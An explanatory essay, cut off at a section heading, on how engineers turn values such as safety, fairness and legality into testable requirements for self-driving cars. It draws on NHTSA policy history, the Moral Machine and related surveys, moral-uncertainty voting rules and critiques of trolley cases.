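# Turning ethical values into engineering requirements for self-driving cars

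## How a self-driving car decides, and what engineers mean by a requirement

A self-driving car is a car with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver while it is engaged. The software decides things that human drivers decide by habit or courtesy, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how much to slow for someone who may be about to step off the kerb. These decisions involve values, which are things people think are worth protecting or pursuing, such as safety, fairness or mobility. Engineers build and test against requirements, which are narrower. A requirement states what a system must do or be, precisely enough that one can check whether the system meets it. Turning values into requirements draws on software engineering, traffic law and moral philosophy, and starts with how the driving software works.

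### From sensors to steering

*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a consultation paper from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), divides the work of an automated driving system into four functions. Sensing gathers data about the surroundings from devices such as cameras and radar. Perception uses the data to identify road users, signs and conditions, such as a cyclist, a red light or roadworks. Planning determines the route and how the car responds to what perception has identified. Control carries out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating.

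Engineers usually add a prediction step between perception and planning. A planner given only a cyclist's current position may steer the car toward a gap that will have closed by the time the car arrives. The planner in *Closing the Loop* (2025), a study of prediction models, therefore uses forecast paths for the surrounding traffic to avoid collisions. These forecasts are uncertain, and many prediction models attach probabilities to them.

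The motion planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes a widely used arrangement with three stages. Route planning finds a way from start to destination, much as a satnav does. Behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre, such as following, changing lanes or yielding. Trajectory planning then works out the exact positions and times for the next few seconds. Route planning does not account for how other road users react in the moment, so behaviour and trajectory planning make most of the choices about how to treat them.

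Some planners learn their behaviour, either by copying recorded driving (imitation learning) or by trial and error against a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). Hu and colleagues, who reviewed 641 papers, say learned planners adapt better to unusual situations but are opaque, which makes it hard to guarantee what they will do in rare cases. For that reason, developers have often used them only to choose manoeuvres, with conventional software underneath as a safeguard. This matters for ethics because engineers can read and edit a written rule but can detect a learned habit only by observing the planner's behaviour.

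### Costs and constraints

At the trajectory stage a conventional planner solves an optimisation problem. Hu and colleagues write it, with the time ahead cut into steps, as

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} J_i(x_i,u_i)+J_N(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad \underline{x}\le x_i\le\overline{x},\qquad \underline{u}\le u_i\le\overline{u},\qquad x_i\in\Omega_{\text{free}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of the car at step $i$ (its position and speed, for example), $u_i$ is the command at that step (steering and acceleration), and $f$ is a model of the car's physics that gives the next state from the current state and command. The cost function $J$ scores each possible manoeuvre so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest cost. The second line lists the constraints, which the planner may not break even if keeping them raises $J$. They require the plan to follow the car's physics,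 hold states and commands within bounds, and keep the car inside $\Omega_{\text{free}}$, the space where it collides with nothing.

The terms in $J$ vary from planner to planner. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one term penalises departures from a reference speed, another sharp steering, and a third hard acceleration and quick movements of the wheel. A fourth covers collision risk, using the probable future positions of other road users. Each term has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. The weights in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) set the relative importance of following the reference path, keeping to the reference commands and moving smoothly. Raising the weight on smoothness makes the car move more gently but stray further from its path. Weights can also change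 during a trip. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization*, a large language model retunes the cost function whenever the car enters a new scene or receives a new request.

Whether engineers treat a traffic rule as a cost or a constraint can change what the car does. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, the oncoming lane is empty, and the law forbids crossing the double line between them. The cost function adds one point for each second of delay and 30 points for crossing the line (the numbers are invented). If the van is forecast to move in 20 seconds, waiting has the lower total, so the car waits. If the forecast is 40 seconds, the car crosses. If the line is a constraint instead, the car stays behind the van until the van moves, however long that takes.

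Engineers have not settled which considerations should be constraints and which should be terms in the cost function. *Closing the Loop* lists traffic rules and collision avoidance among the possible constraints, next to the physical limits of the vehicle. The path planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) puts both in the cost function, where penalties for poor clearance from obstacles and for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit are added to those for a long or jerky path. Such a planner can break a traffic rule if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Making the rules constraints prevents this, but leaves the planner with no permitted option when every available manoeuvre breaks one of them.

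### What makes a statement a requirement

Traffic rules are written for people and are not ready-made engineering requirements. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) takes an example from the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. Under Rule 163, a driver who has overtaken should return to the left at the first opportunity, but without cutting in. A learner driver can follow that, but it fails as a requirement because two testers could watch the same manoeuvre, disagree about whether the car cut in, and have no way to settle it.

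A usable version might read, "After overtaking, the car shall start to move back only when the overtaken vehicle, at its present speed, would need at least two seconds to reach the car's rear bumper, and shall finish the move within six seconds of that gap opening." (Again, the figures are only for illustration.) A tester can measure both intervals from a recording and determine whether the car complied. The new version still doesn't say what the car should do when the left-hand lane is full of slow traffic, for instance, but its precision makes such omissions easy to find.

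NHTSA applies a similar test to its own safety standards. For each one, the agency must choose an objective metric and set a minimum level of performance on it. In the overtaking example, the metric is the gap in seconds and the minimum is two. The agency warns that a standard written too early may use the wrong metric and give people an unreliable sense of security.

Nobody could write requirements for the right behaviour on every road, so developers first define the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. One system might cover city streets in a single district, by day and by night, up to 40 mph, but not in snow. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most systems that developers are considering for deployment depend on defining this domain carefully, since it keeps specifying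 behaviour manageable. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (everywhere and in all conditions). From level 3 upward, the system does the whole driving task while it is engaged, though at level 3 a person must stay ready to take over.

Requirements engineering is the work of finding, analysing, writing down, checking and updating requirements. It starts with elicitation, which means finding out from people, laws and documents what a system should do. Analysis identifies gaps and conflicts in the results and derives further requirements from existing ones. Specification means writing the requirements down, and management means keeping them current as the system, the law or the surroundings change. Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er)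 Autonomous Systems*, looked for these activities in published frameworks for ethical AI and found that they received little systematic attention, even though the design stage of an AI project has much the same aims.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones. Engineers could verify the overtaking requirement by measuring the gap in thousands of simulated manoeuvres. To validate it, they would have to find out whether two seconds is enough, on wet roads as well as dry ones, for the other driver not to have to brake. A car can pass every verification test and still alarm the drivers it overtakes if the required gap is too short. Where values are at stake, validation is probably harder than verification, because people who disagree about how a car should treat pedestrians will also disagree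 about whether a given requirement is right, and measurement can't resolve that disagreement.

### The ethics item in US guidance, 2016–2017

The US government faced this difficulty publicly in September 2016, when NHTSA published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. The policy asked companies that build or test automated vehicles to explain, in a voluntary letter, how they had dealt with fifteen items. Most were familiar engineering topics, such as crashworthiness or the definition of the operational design domain, but one was "ethical considerations". The agency's summary, *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety* (2016), described this item only as the way programmers prepare vehicles for "conflict dilemmas on the road", but the item itself covered more.

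NHTSA argued that software can contain a decision rule with serious ethical consequences even if no programmer intended one, and it wanted companies to make such decisions "consciously and intentionally". It named three objectives that most drivers share (safety, mobility and legality) and noted that they are usually compatible but sometimes conflict, as when a vehicle blocks the lane and a car must cross a double yellow line to get past. It also raised the case where one person can be protected only by endangering another. It said companies should develop their answers openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

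*A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) reports that some manufacturers and professional engineering organisations supported the item in principle but objected that engineers had no method for meeting it. In *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Needs the Professional Engineer*, the National Society of Professional Engineers complained that the policy left the ethical challenges unresolved, and wanted a licensed engineer to vouch for each design with a personal seal. People at a public meeting asked what criteria the agency would use to assess the letters, according to the agency's summary, *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Public Meeting* (2016).

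Companies and trade groups disagreed, though. Apple (2016) commended NHTSA for raising ethics and wanted companies to also consider privacy, security, and the effects on employment and public spaces. Global Automakers, a trade association, thought lawmakers should solve part of the problem. According to NHTSA's *Summary of Comments at December 12, 2016 Public Meeting* (2016), it proposed adding clear exceptions to traffic laws, so that a car could legally cross the centre line to pass a cyclist. Such exceptions would remove many conflicts between legality and the other two objectives, but they wouldn't resolve conflicts between one person's safety and another person's mobility.

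In September 2017 NHTSA issued new voluntary guidance that cut the list from fifteen items to twelve and dropped ethical considerations. The agency explained that December, in *Reports, Forms, and Record Keeping Requirements* (2017), that it had concentrated on items that affect vehicle safety, have a consensus on what is acceptable, and can be measured in a workable way. NHTSA still called ethics essential but said it had neither a consensus nor a metric, and promised to research it further with stakeholders (the people who use a system or are affected by it). The R Street Institute, a think tank, welcomed the removal. Millar and colleagues report that some state transport departments and consumer groups asked for the item back, and that the public discussion planned in the 2016 policy never happened.

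An engineer would reject a bad requirement for much the same reasons NHTSA gave, but those reasons are weaker grounds for dropping the question. The 2016 item asked companies to explain how they made certain decisions, rather than setting a standard of ethical driving. A regulator can check that a company has given an explanation even without agreement on which decisions are right. The engineers' complaint about method was harder to answer.

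### A pedestrian at the kerb

Millar and colleagues set out to supply such a method, and they used a workshop at Stanford University to try it on a small, ordinary scene. A car is approaching a pedestrian crossing and is 100 feet (30 metres) away, on a road with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). A pedestrian stands at the edge, with a 20% probability of stepping out. The participants had to determine what the car should do, with the help of California's law on pedestrian crossings, stopping-distance curves and injury curves.

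A car travelling at the speed limit covers the 100 feet to the crossing in about 2.7 seconds. Ignoring any delay before the brakes take hold, moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared stops it in roughly 68 feet, and emergency braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road stops it in roughly 29 feet. The car can therefore hold its speed for a little under a second and still stop without throwing anyone forward. With emergency braking, it can hold its speed for almost two seconds before it is too late to stop short of the crossing.

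The decision involves several values. Safety mainly concerns the pedestrian, who would suffer most of the injury in a collision, but hard braking also puts the passengers and anyone following closely at some risk. The pedestrian and the passenger both want mobility, which means getting where they are going without delay, but as Millar and colleagues point out, neither can have as much of it as possible without taking some from the other. Legality matters because California places duties on drivers at crossings. Passengers also care about comfort, which the smoothness terms in a cost function already serve.

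The 20% estimate comes from the prediction step and is less reliable than it looks. Some of the four in five pedestrians expected to stay where they are may be waiting only because the car has not slowed down, and they might take slowing as a signal to cross. A car that stopped every time might therefore delay its passengers needlessly in fewer than four cases in five.

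## Why "drive ethically" cannot serve as a requirement

An engineer can't tell from the requirement "the car shall drive ethically" whether the car should slow for a pedestrian at the kerb. Part of the problem is imprecise wording, which engineers could tighten. But people also disagree about what ethical driving is, and tighter wording would only make those disagreements easier to see.

### Three moral readings of the crossing

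Philosophers group most theories of right action into three families. In consequentialist theories, whether an action is right depends on its outcomes. In duty-based (deontological) theories, it depends on whether the action respects duties and rights, and in virtue ethics, it depends on what a person of good character would do.

For the consequentialist reading, suppose the car can either ease off now or keep its speed until the pedestrian moves. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets out the standard model of such a choice. The car should pick the action that maximises

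$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where each $\omega_i$ is a way the situation might turn out (the pedestrian steps out, or stays put), $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability of it, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what then happens if the car takes that action.

This example uses invented numbers to calculate harm instead of value, with one second of passenger delay as the unit. Easing off causes 4 units of harm whatever the pedestrian does. Keeping speed causes none if the pedestrian stays and 50 if the pedestrian steps out, which covers the emergency braking, the fright and the chance of an injury. If the probability of stepping out is 20%, keeping speed has an expected harm of 10, so the car should ease off. At 5%, the expected harm is 2.5, so the car should keep its speed. If the passenger is on the way to hospital and the delay counts for 15 instead of 4, the car should keep its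 speed even at 20%.

A duty-based reading can reverse the last two verdicts. The philosopher Philippa Foot, whose argument Keeling recounts, distinguished negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, from positive duties to help people, and held that it is worse to kill one person than to let several die. Getting a passenger somewhere on time is at most a positive duty, while injuring the pedestrian would breach a negative one. On this view the car should slow down at 5% too, even if it is taking the passenger to hospital. Taken strictly, though, the same reasoning would make the car crawl past everyone on every pavement, since the risk is never zero. A duty-based requirement therefore still needs a probability below which a risk doesn't count.

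Duty-based theories also differ among themselves. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) turns several moral principles into code. One of its duty-based principles treats the law as the moral rule and protects pedestrians who cross legally, so its verdict could change if the pedestrian crossed against the signal.

On a virtue-based reading, how the car is driven also matters. A considerate driver slows early enough for the pedestrian to notice, and doesn't race up to the crossing and brake at the last moment, even if the car would stop in the same place either way. With a passenger bound for hospital, such a driver might hurry but would still try not to frighten anyone. This reading is the hardest of the three to program. Kuilman and colleagues left virtue ethics out because it is hard to formalise.

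Keeling argues that even requiring the car only to minimise expected harm means adopting a contested moral theory. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, but if it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist will die. To minimise harm, the car must ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this is too much to demand, and he infers that it matters whether the car does harm or merely allows it. The formula can accommodate this distinction by setting $u$ lower for an outcome in which the car kills someone than for one in which it lets someone die, but somebody has to decide how much lower.

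These differences may matter less in ordinary traffic than in philosophical debate. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to rate how acceptably a driver had behaved in everyday scenes, such as a parent on the school run meeting a yellow light. The ethicists divided almost evenly between the three families of theory, but their preferred theory made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave to the driver's character, to rule-keeping or to the outcome. However, they were judging human drivers in stories with strongly drawn characters (one was an abusive parent), and an engineer can't work out from their agreement that a driver behaved well how probable a hazard must be before a car should slow down.

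### What people approve of and what they would buy

If theory doesn't settle the matter, a company could ask the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents, conducted between June and November 2015. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a survey of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

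The same people did not want such a car for themselves. In a survey of 259 people who imagined riding with a family member, the median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers was 50 on a 100-point scale, against 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to minimise casualties. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people agree that everyone would be better off with casualty-minimising cars, but each person has a reason to ride in a protective one. They warn that a law imposing casualty-minimising cars could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology.

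The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were not a representative sample. Nobody could buy the cars, so the purchase figures are participants' guesses about what they would do. But the gap is wide and appears in several of the surveys. The same people specified one car as citizens and a different one as customers, so engineers eliciting requirements can't tell from the data which to build.

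*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the player chose between them. The groups differed on nine factors, including age, number, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Players saw 13 dilemmas per session, nearly all of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities.

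The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a group's probability of survival, averaged over all the other factors. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young people over old. Being young instead of old raised the probability by 0.49, so players spared the younger group in about three out of four such choices. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

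Players' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion had little effect on their choices, but their country had a larger one. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a "Southern" one made up largely of Latin American countries. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. If a company programmed its cars to follow local opinion, they would therefore protect jaywalkers differently on either side of some borders.

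### Surveys as specifications

Awad and colleagues did not propose programming these preferences into cars. They acknowledged that their players were self-selected and warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. They did suggest the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussion, but even that has drawn objections. One of the three, sparing the young, conflicts with official guidance, because a German ethics commission proposed in 2017 to prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* adds that the ranking varies by region, and that in Eastern countries sparing the lawful ranked above sparing the young.

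*Machine Ethics* makes a more basic objection, that a survey can record social customs but ethics does not consist in imitating the majority. Keeling accepts that a solution needs broad public acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since the public could endorse an immoral principle. If he is right, a survey can rule out some requirements but can't by itself justify any.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, questioned whether the game had measured what people want. Every dilemma forced a choice between two groups, so players could not say that the car should ignore a feature. They recruited 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who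 were given the third option chose equal treatment.

Awad and colleagues published a reply alongside Bigman and Gray's comment. They said the third option was more attractive because it left out the word "kill", which appeared in the first two, and that one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Support for equal treatment fell when Bigman and Gray reworded the option in a second study, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished data from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each factor after their session, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most of the slider results matched the game's, including the preference for the young. On social status, however, players had favoured high-status characters in the game but chose equality on the slider.

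Age remains in dispute. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and the elderly equally, while the slider answers clearly favored the young. The slider users had just made 13 forced choices, and each slider started at a position estimated from those choices, which may have pulled the answers toward the game's results. Either way, an engineer who copied a survey result into a requirement would also be copying the way the question was phrased.

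These surveys also treat deaths as certain, while the car at the crossing faces a 20% chance that someone steps out. In the experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people were more willing to save the pedestrians when the pedestrians were at higher risk. That risk generally did not have to be as high as the driver's for people to choose to save them. Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied everyday traffic instead of crashes in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Participants in a representative German survey used interactive pictures of traffic scenes to choose how the car should drive. Their choices differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. That fits poorly with the self-protective buyers of 2015. Perhaps people will share a small risk but not accept a certain death, or perhaps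 they answer differently when nobody mentions buying the car. If the first explanation is right, surveys about risk are the better guide to ordinary driving.

### Words that depend on the situation

Even people who share a value can't test a car against the name of that value alone. The Highway Code's "do not cut in" has a similar problem, as does another of its rules, cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues, which tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car complies depends partly on the other driver, who may speed up, or brake out of caution when there was plenty of room. To specify the rule, engineers have to assume something about how other people drive, and if that assumption is wrong, the design may not be safe.

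"Safe" is similarly incomplete because it doesn't specify whose safety is meant. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares planners that minimise only the car's own collision risk with planners that also estimate risk from other road users' perspectives. These risks generally differ, since a pedestrian doesn't know the car's plan. When the planner estimated that others could predict the car's motion, the risk to everyone fell and the car could drive more assertively; otherwise, it drove conservatively.

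More exact wording doesn't always help. "Fair" at the crossing could mean that pedestrians and passengers wait equally long on average, that whoever arrives first goes first, or that the person with the most to lose in a collision has priority. An engineer can define each of these exactly and test it, but a car that meets one will sometimes fail another. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) regard this as the distinguishing feature of ethical requirements, which can lack a single correct interpretation even when stated explicitly.

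### One policy across a fleet

Software applies one policy at every crossing, whereas a human driver decides afresh at each one. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the car keeps its speed whenever the probability that a waiting pedestrian will step out is under 5%, and that this causes one collision in every 100,000 such approaches. Someone who drove past one waiting pedestrian a day would go about 270 years between collisions. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each passing ten waiting pedestrians a day, would have ten collisions daily. If every car slowed down instead, losing 4 seconds each time, the passengers would lose a total of about 1,100 hours a day. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh those ten collisions against those 1,100 hours, which no individual driver has to do.

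Bonnefon and colleagues also point out that with millions of cars on the road, even unlikely situations are bound to occur. And people who would excuse a driver for a split-second mistake may not excuse a company that chose the same behaviour months in advance.

Repeating the same error across a fleet can also put a particular group of people at greater risk. If the prediction software underestimates how often people in wheelchairs set off from the kerb, every car in the fleet will slow too little for them at every crossing. A prejudiced or inattentive human driver makes this mistake only where that person drives. However, engineers can correct a whole fleet with a single update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

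### What the law leaves open

A company needs to require the car to obey the law, but that is not enough to make it drive considerately. A car that approaches the crossing at the full 25 mph and brakes hard when the pedestrian steps out may break no law and still terrify the pedestrian. Considerate driving may also break the law, as when a driver edges past the stop line at a red light to let an ambulance through.

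Autili and colleagues describe the gap using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers the limits set by law, regulation and safety requirements, and soft ethics covers the choices that remain within those limits. In their example of an environmental monitoring drone, aviation rules restrict where it may fly but leave open how much it should disturb wildlife or record nearby residents to get better data. Similarly, the law may set a top speed and a duty to give way at the crossing, but still permit anything from a brisk approach to a timid one.

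In road traffic, however, the law does not always set a fixed boundary within which choice is free. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that traffic rules have many exceptions and can conflict depending on the context, so the boundary is sometimes unclear. Legal duties might still serve the narrower purpose of setting a benchmark for acceptable risk.

### Testing without an agreed answer

To test software, an engineer compares what it did with what it should have done. Software engineers call the source of the right answer a test oracle. The oracle for the two-second overtaking gap is a clock, but there is no oracle for "considerate". Suppose a recording shows that the car slowed to 15 mph and the pedestrian stepped back from the kerb. One assessor might pass the car for slowing, and another might fail it for making the pedestrian give way.

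A company could have a panel of judges rate the car's driving instead, but Cecchini and colleagues found that ethicists' verdicts depended on how the traffic scenes were presented. About half of the ethicists read the scenes as text, and the rest watched them as video clips. On a 10-point scale, the readers rated drivers who kept the traffic rules 1.37 points lower than drivers who broke them, while the viewers rated the rule-keepers 1.66 points higher. The outcome of a scene affected the readers' ratings a good deal and the viewers' hardly at all. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for these differences. A panel might judge more consistently if the scenes had less vivid characters, but a company would have to check this first, because otherwise the same car could pass when judged from video and fail when judged from text.

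A car can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. Kuilman and colleagues imagine a system that learns to treat "halfway across the crossing" as "crossing legally" because its training data contained no counterexamples. It would do well on tests that resembled the data but misjudge people on the road.

Autili and colleagues propose that engineers write "meta-requirements" instead of fixing the ethical behaviour in advance. These would specify how the system, while running, gathers people's preferences, detects conflicts between them and stays within the law. The system would then negotiate between the people it affects, and a tester could at least check whether it had followed the procedure. But this is a research agenda rather than a working method, and it suits a drone better than a car, because the pedestrian at the crossing has under three seconds before the car arrives and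 no way to join a negotiation.

### Voting on what to do

Some philosophers take it for granted that moral disagreement will last, and look for reasonable ways to act in spite of it. They call the problem normative uncertainty, which means not knowing what one ought to do, as opposed to not knowing the facts. One proposal is to weight each theory's verdict by one's credence in it, that is, one's degree of confidence that the theory is right. The expected choiceworthiness of an action $a$ is then

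$$EC(a)=\sum_{j} C(T_j)\,CW_j(a)$$

where $C(T_j)$ is the credence in theory $T_j$ and $CW_j(a)$ is how highly that theory rates the action. The weak point is that all the ratings must be on one scale, and nobody has an agreed rate for converting seconds of delay into breaches of duty. If one theory treats endangering a pedestrian as infinitely bad, it decides every case, however little credence it has.

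Voting avoids the common scale by using only rankings. Take the crossing at a 5% probability, add the option of stopping altogether, and suppose that a company has settled on the following credences and rankings (all invented):

| View | Credence | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 40% | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop |
| Duty-based | 35% | Stop | Ease off | Keep speed |
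| Virtue-based | 25% | Ease off | Stop | Keep speed |

Under the "my favourite theory" rule, the car follows the view with the highest credence and keeps its speed. A simple vote on first choices gives the same result, even though the other two views, with 60% of the credence between them, rank keeping speed last. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Multiplying the points by each view's percentage credence gives 125 for easing off, 95 for stopping and 80 for keeping speed. The car therefore eases off, an option that no view ranks last.

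Now add a fourth option, stopping a metre further back, and suppose that every view ranks it just below stopping. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. Stopping now scores 195 and easing off 190, so the car stops, even though no view has changed its ranking of the original three options. This could happen often in a motion planner that compares many nearly identical manoeuvres. MacAskill has suggested a way to cover the range of options evenly, but Kuilman and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because the result still depends on how someone describes the alternatives. Other voting rules have other faults, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ranked rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

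Kuilman and colleagues tried such voting on data from the Moral Machine. For each of the 51,122 players who had completed all 13 dilemmas, they inferred credences in six principles, three utilitarian and three duty-based, from the share of the player's choices that fitted each principle. They then filled a 100-member "moral parliament" in proportion to these credences and had it vote by majority, Borda count and favourite theory. The Borda count's decisions seemed to fit more of the principles on average, but the results varied so much between dilemmas that the researchers would not call it better.

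The researchers acknowledged reasons for caution. The dilemmas contained only certain deaths, and people whose outlook fits none of the six principles were not really represented in the parliament. Coding the principles also required crude assumptions. To apply the principle of maximising years of life, the researchers treated every child as 10 years old, every adult as 35 and every senior as 60, with a life expectancy of 85 for all. A vote can pick an option once somebody has chosen the principles, the options and the voting rule, and those choices are also moral.

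### What better engineering could remove

By consequentialist reasoning, the car at the crossing should ease off when $pH > D$, where $p$ is the probability that the pedestrian steps out, $H$ is the harm if that happens while the car is keeping its speed, and $D$ is the downside of easing off. Engineers can work on all three. Better prediction moves $p$ closer to 0 or 1, so the car slows less often for someone who would not have crossed. Detecting the pedestrian sooner allows gentler slowing, which lowers $D$, and better brakes reduce the chance of injury, which is part of $H$.

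Engineers can reduce the vagueness, for example by replacing "considerate" with specific speeds and distances for a school street in the rain. Lawmakers can help by writing exceptions into traffic rules that now conflict. Enough of this work would probably make some apparent moral dilemmas disappear, but predictions of what pedestrians will do can never be perfect, because pedestrians also react to the car.

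$H$ also depends on how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid an injury, and no sensor can measure that. A duty-based critic would deny that delays and injuries should be added together. Someone also has to decide whether a pedestrian who crosses against the signal has a weaker claim to protection, and whether the car should follow what people approve of as citizens or what they would pay for as customers. If the requirements leave these questions open, whoever sets the weights in the cost function will answer them.

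## Choosing which situations the requirements must cover

Before engineers can write requirements, they have to decide which situations to cover. They can't specify and test everything, so time spent on one kind of situation leaves less for others. Public debate about self-driving cars has concentrated on crashes in which somebody is certain to die. A car may never encounter such a crash, but it passes cyclists and approaches crossings every day.

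### The trolley and the tunnel

The trolley problem comes from moral philosophy. In Philippa Foot's original case, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can either stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think it is acceptable to steer but not to push, although both choices sacrifice one person to save five. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) points out that, strictly speaking, the "problem" is to explain why people judge the two cases differently.

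Writers on self-driving cars use the term "trolley case" more loosely. Keeling applies it to any situation in which the car must choose between two actions whose outcomes are known in advance, each action affects at least two parties, and neither action satisfies the interests of all of them. The Moral Machine's dilemmas fit this description.

The tunnel problem does too. The philosopher Jason Millar, later the lead author of the study that used the crossing scene, published it in June 2014. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar wrote in The Conversation that the dilemma has no correct answer. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he was mainly concerned with who should decide how the car reacts, a question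 he thought people had neglected. When Robohub polled its readers on the tunnel problem, about 48% found it easy to answer. Those who would kill the child were almost as likely to find it easy as those who would kill the passenger.

### Objections to trolley cases

Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases are a poor model for real crashes. One reason is that a bystander at the switch knows who will die on each track, whereas a car has only estimates, such as a 20% chance that a pedestrian will step out. Another is that philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore questions of responsibility, such as whether the person at the switch would go to prison, but nobody can ignore them after a real crash. When one of Google's experimental cars collided with a bus in 2016, the company accepted part of the responsibility and promised to make its software better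 at predicting what buses will do. Drawing on the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, Nyholm adds that the people on the tracks are all equally innocent. In traffic, one person's recklessness has often created the danger, and it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could be in a trolley case and still have enough control to choose. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can probably avoid the dilemma, while one moving too fast for that probably can't steer reliably toward a chosen outcome. Rebecca Davnall goes further and argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the best response is always the car's best emergency stop, because tyres have limited grip and turning uses some of the grip needed for braking. Her argument assumes the car is working normally,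 so it doesn't cover brake failure.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that planners don't make single, isolated decisions. She expects many to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions without full knowledge of the surroundings. The planner's belief is a probability for each state the world might be in. The planner chooses each action to get the best total result over the series, then updates the belief from new sensor readings before choosing again.

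In the earlier invented crossing example, easing off caused 4 units of harm, and the pedestrian had a 20% probability of stepping out. Suppose the car can instead slow very slightly for half a second, causing 1 unit of harm, and that this is long enough to see what the pedestrian will do. If the pedestrian is about to step out, the car eases off fully, causing another 4 units; otherwise it carries on. The average harm is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 units, less than half that of easing off immediately. A trolley case excludes this option because the car must choose without waiting for more information.

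Roff also argues that a planner that learns from rewards would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs at trolley cases, and that somebody would have to specify the right answer beforehand, even though people disagree about what it is. If engineers write the cost function by hand instead, the car needs no practice runs, but they still have to choose the numbers.

Other critics think the choice between victims is less interesting than the decisions that led to it. Allen Wood, whom Nyholm quotes, says the real moral issue in many trolley cases is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. In the tunnel case, an engineer following Wood would ask how fast a car should approach a tunnel entrance that someone might run across. Engineers can test answers to that question, and a good answer would prevent some of the deaths, while answering Millar's version would only settle who dies.

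### Keeling's defence

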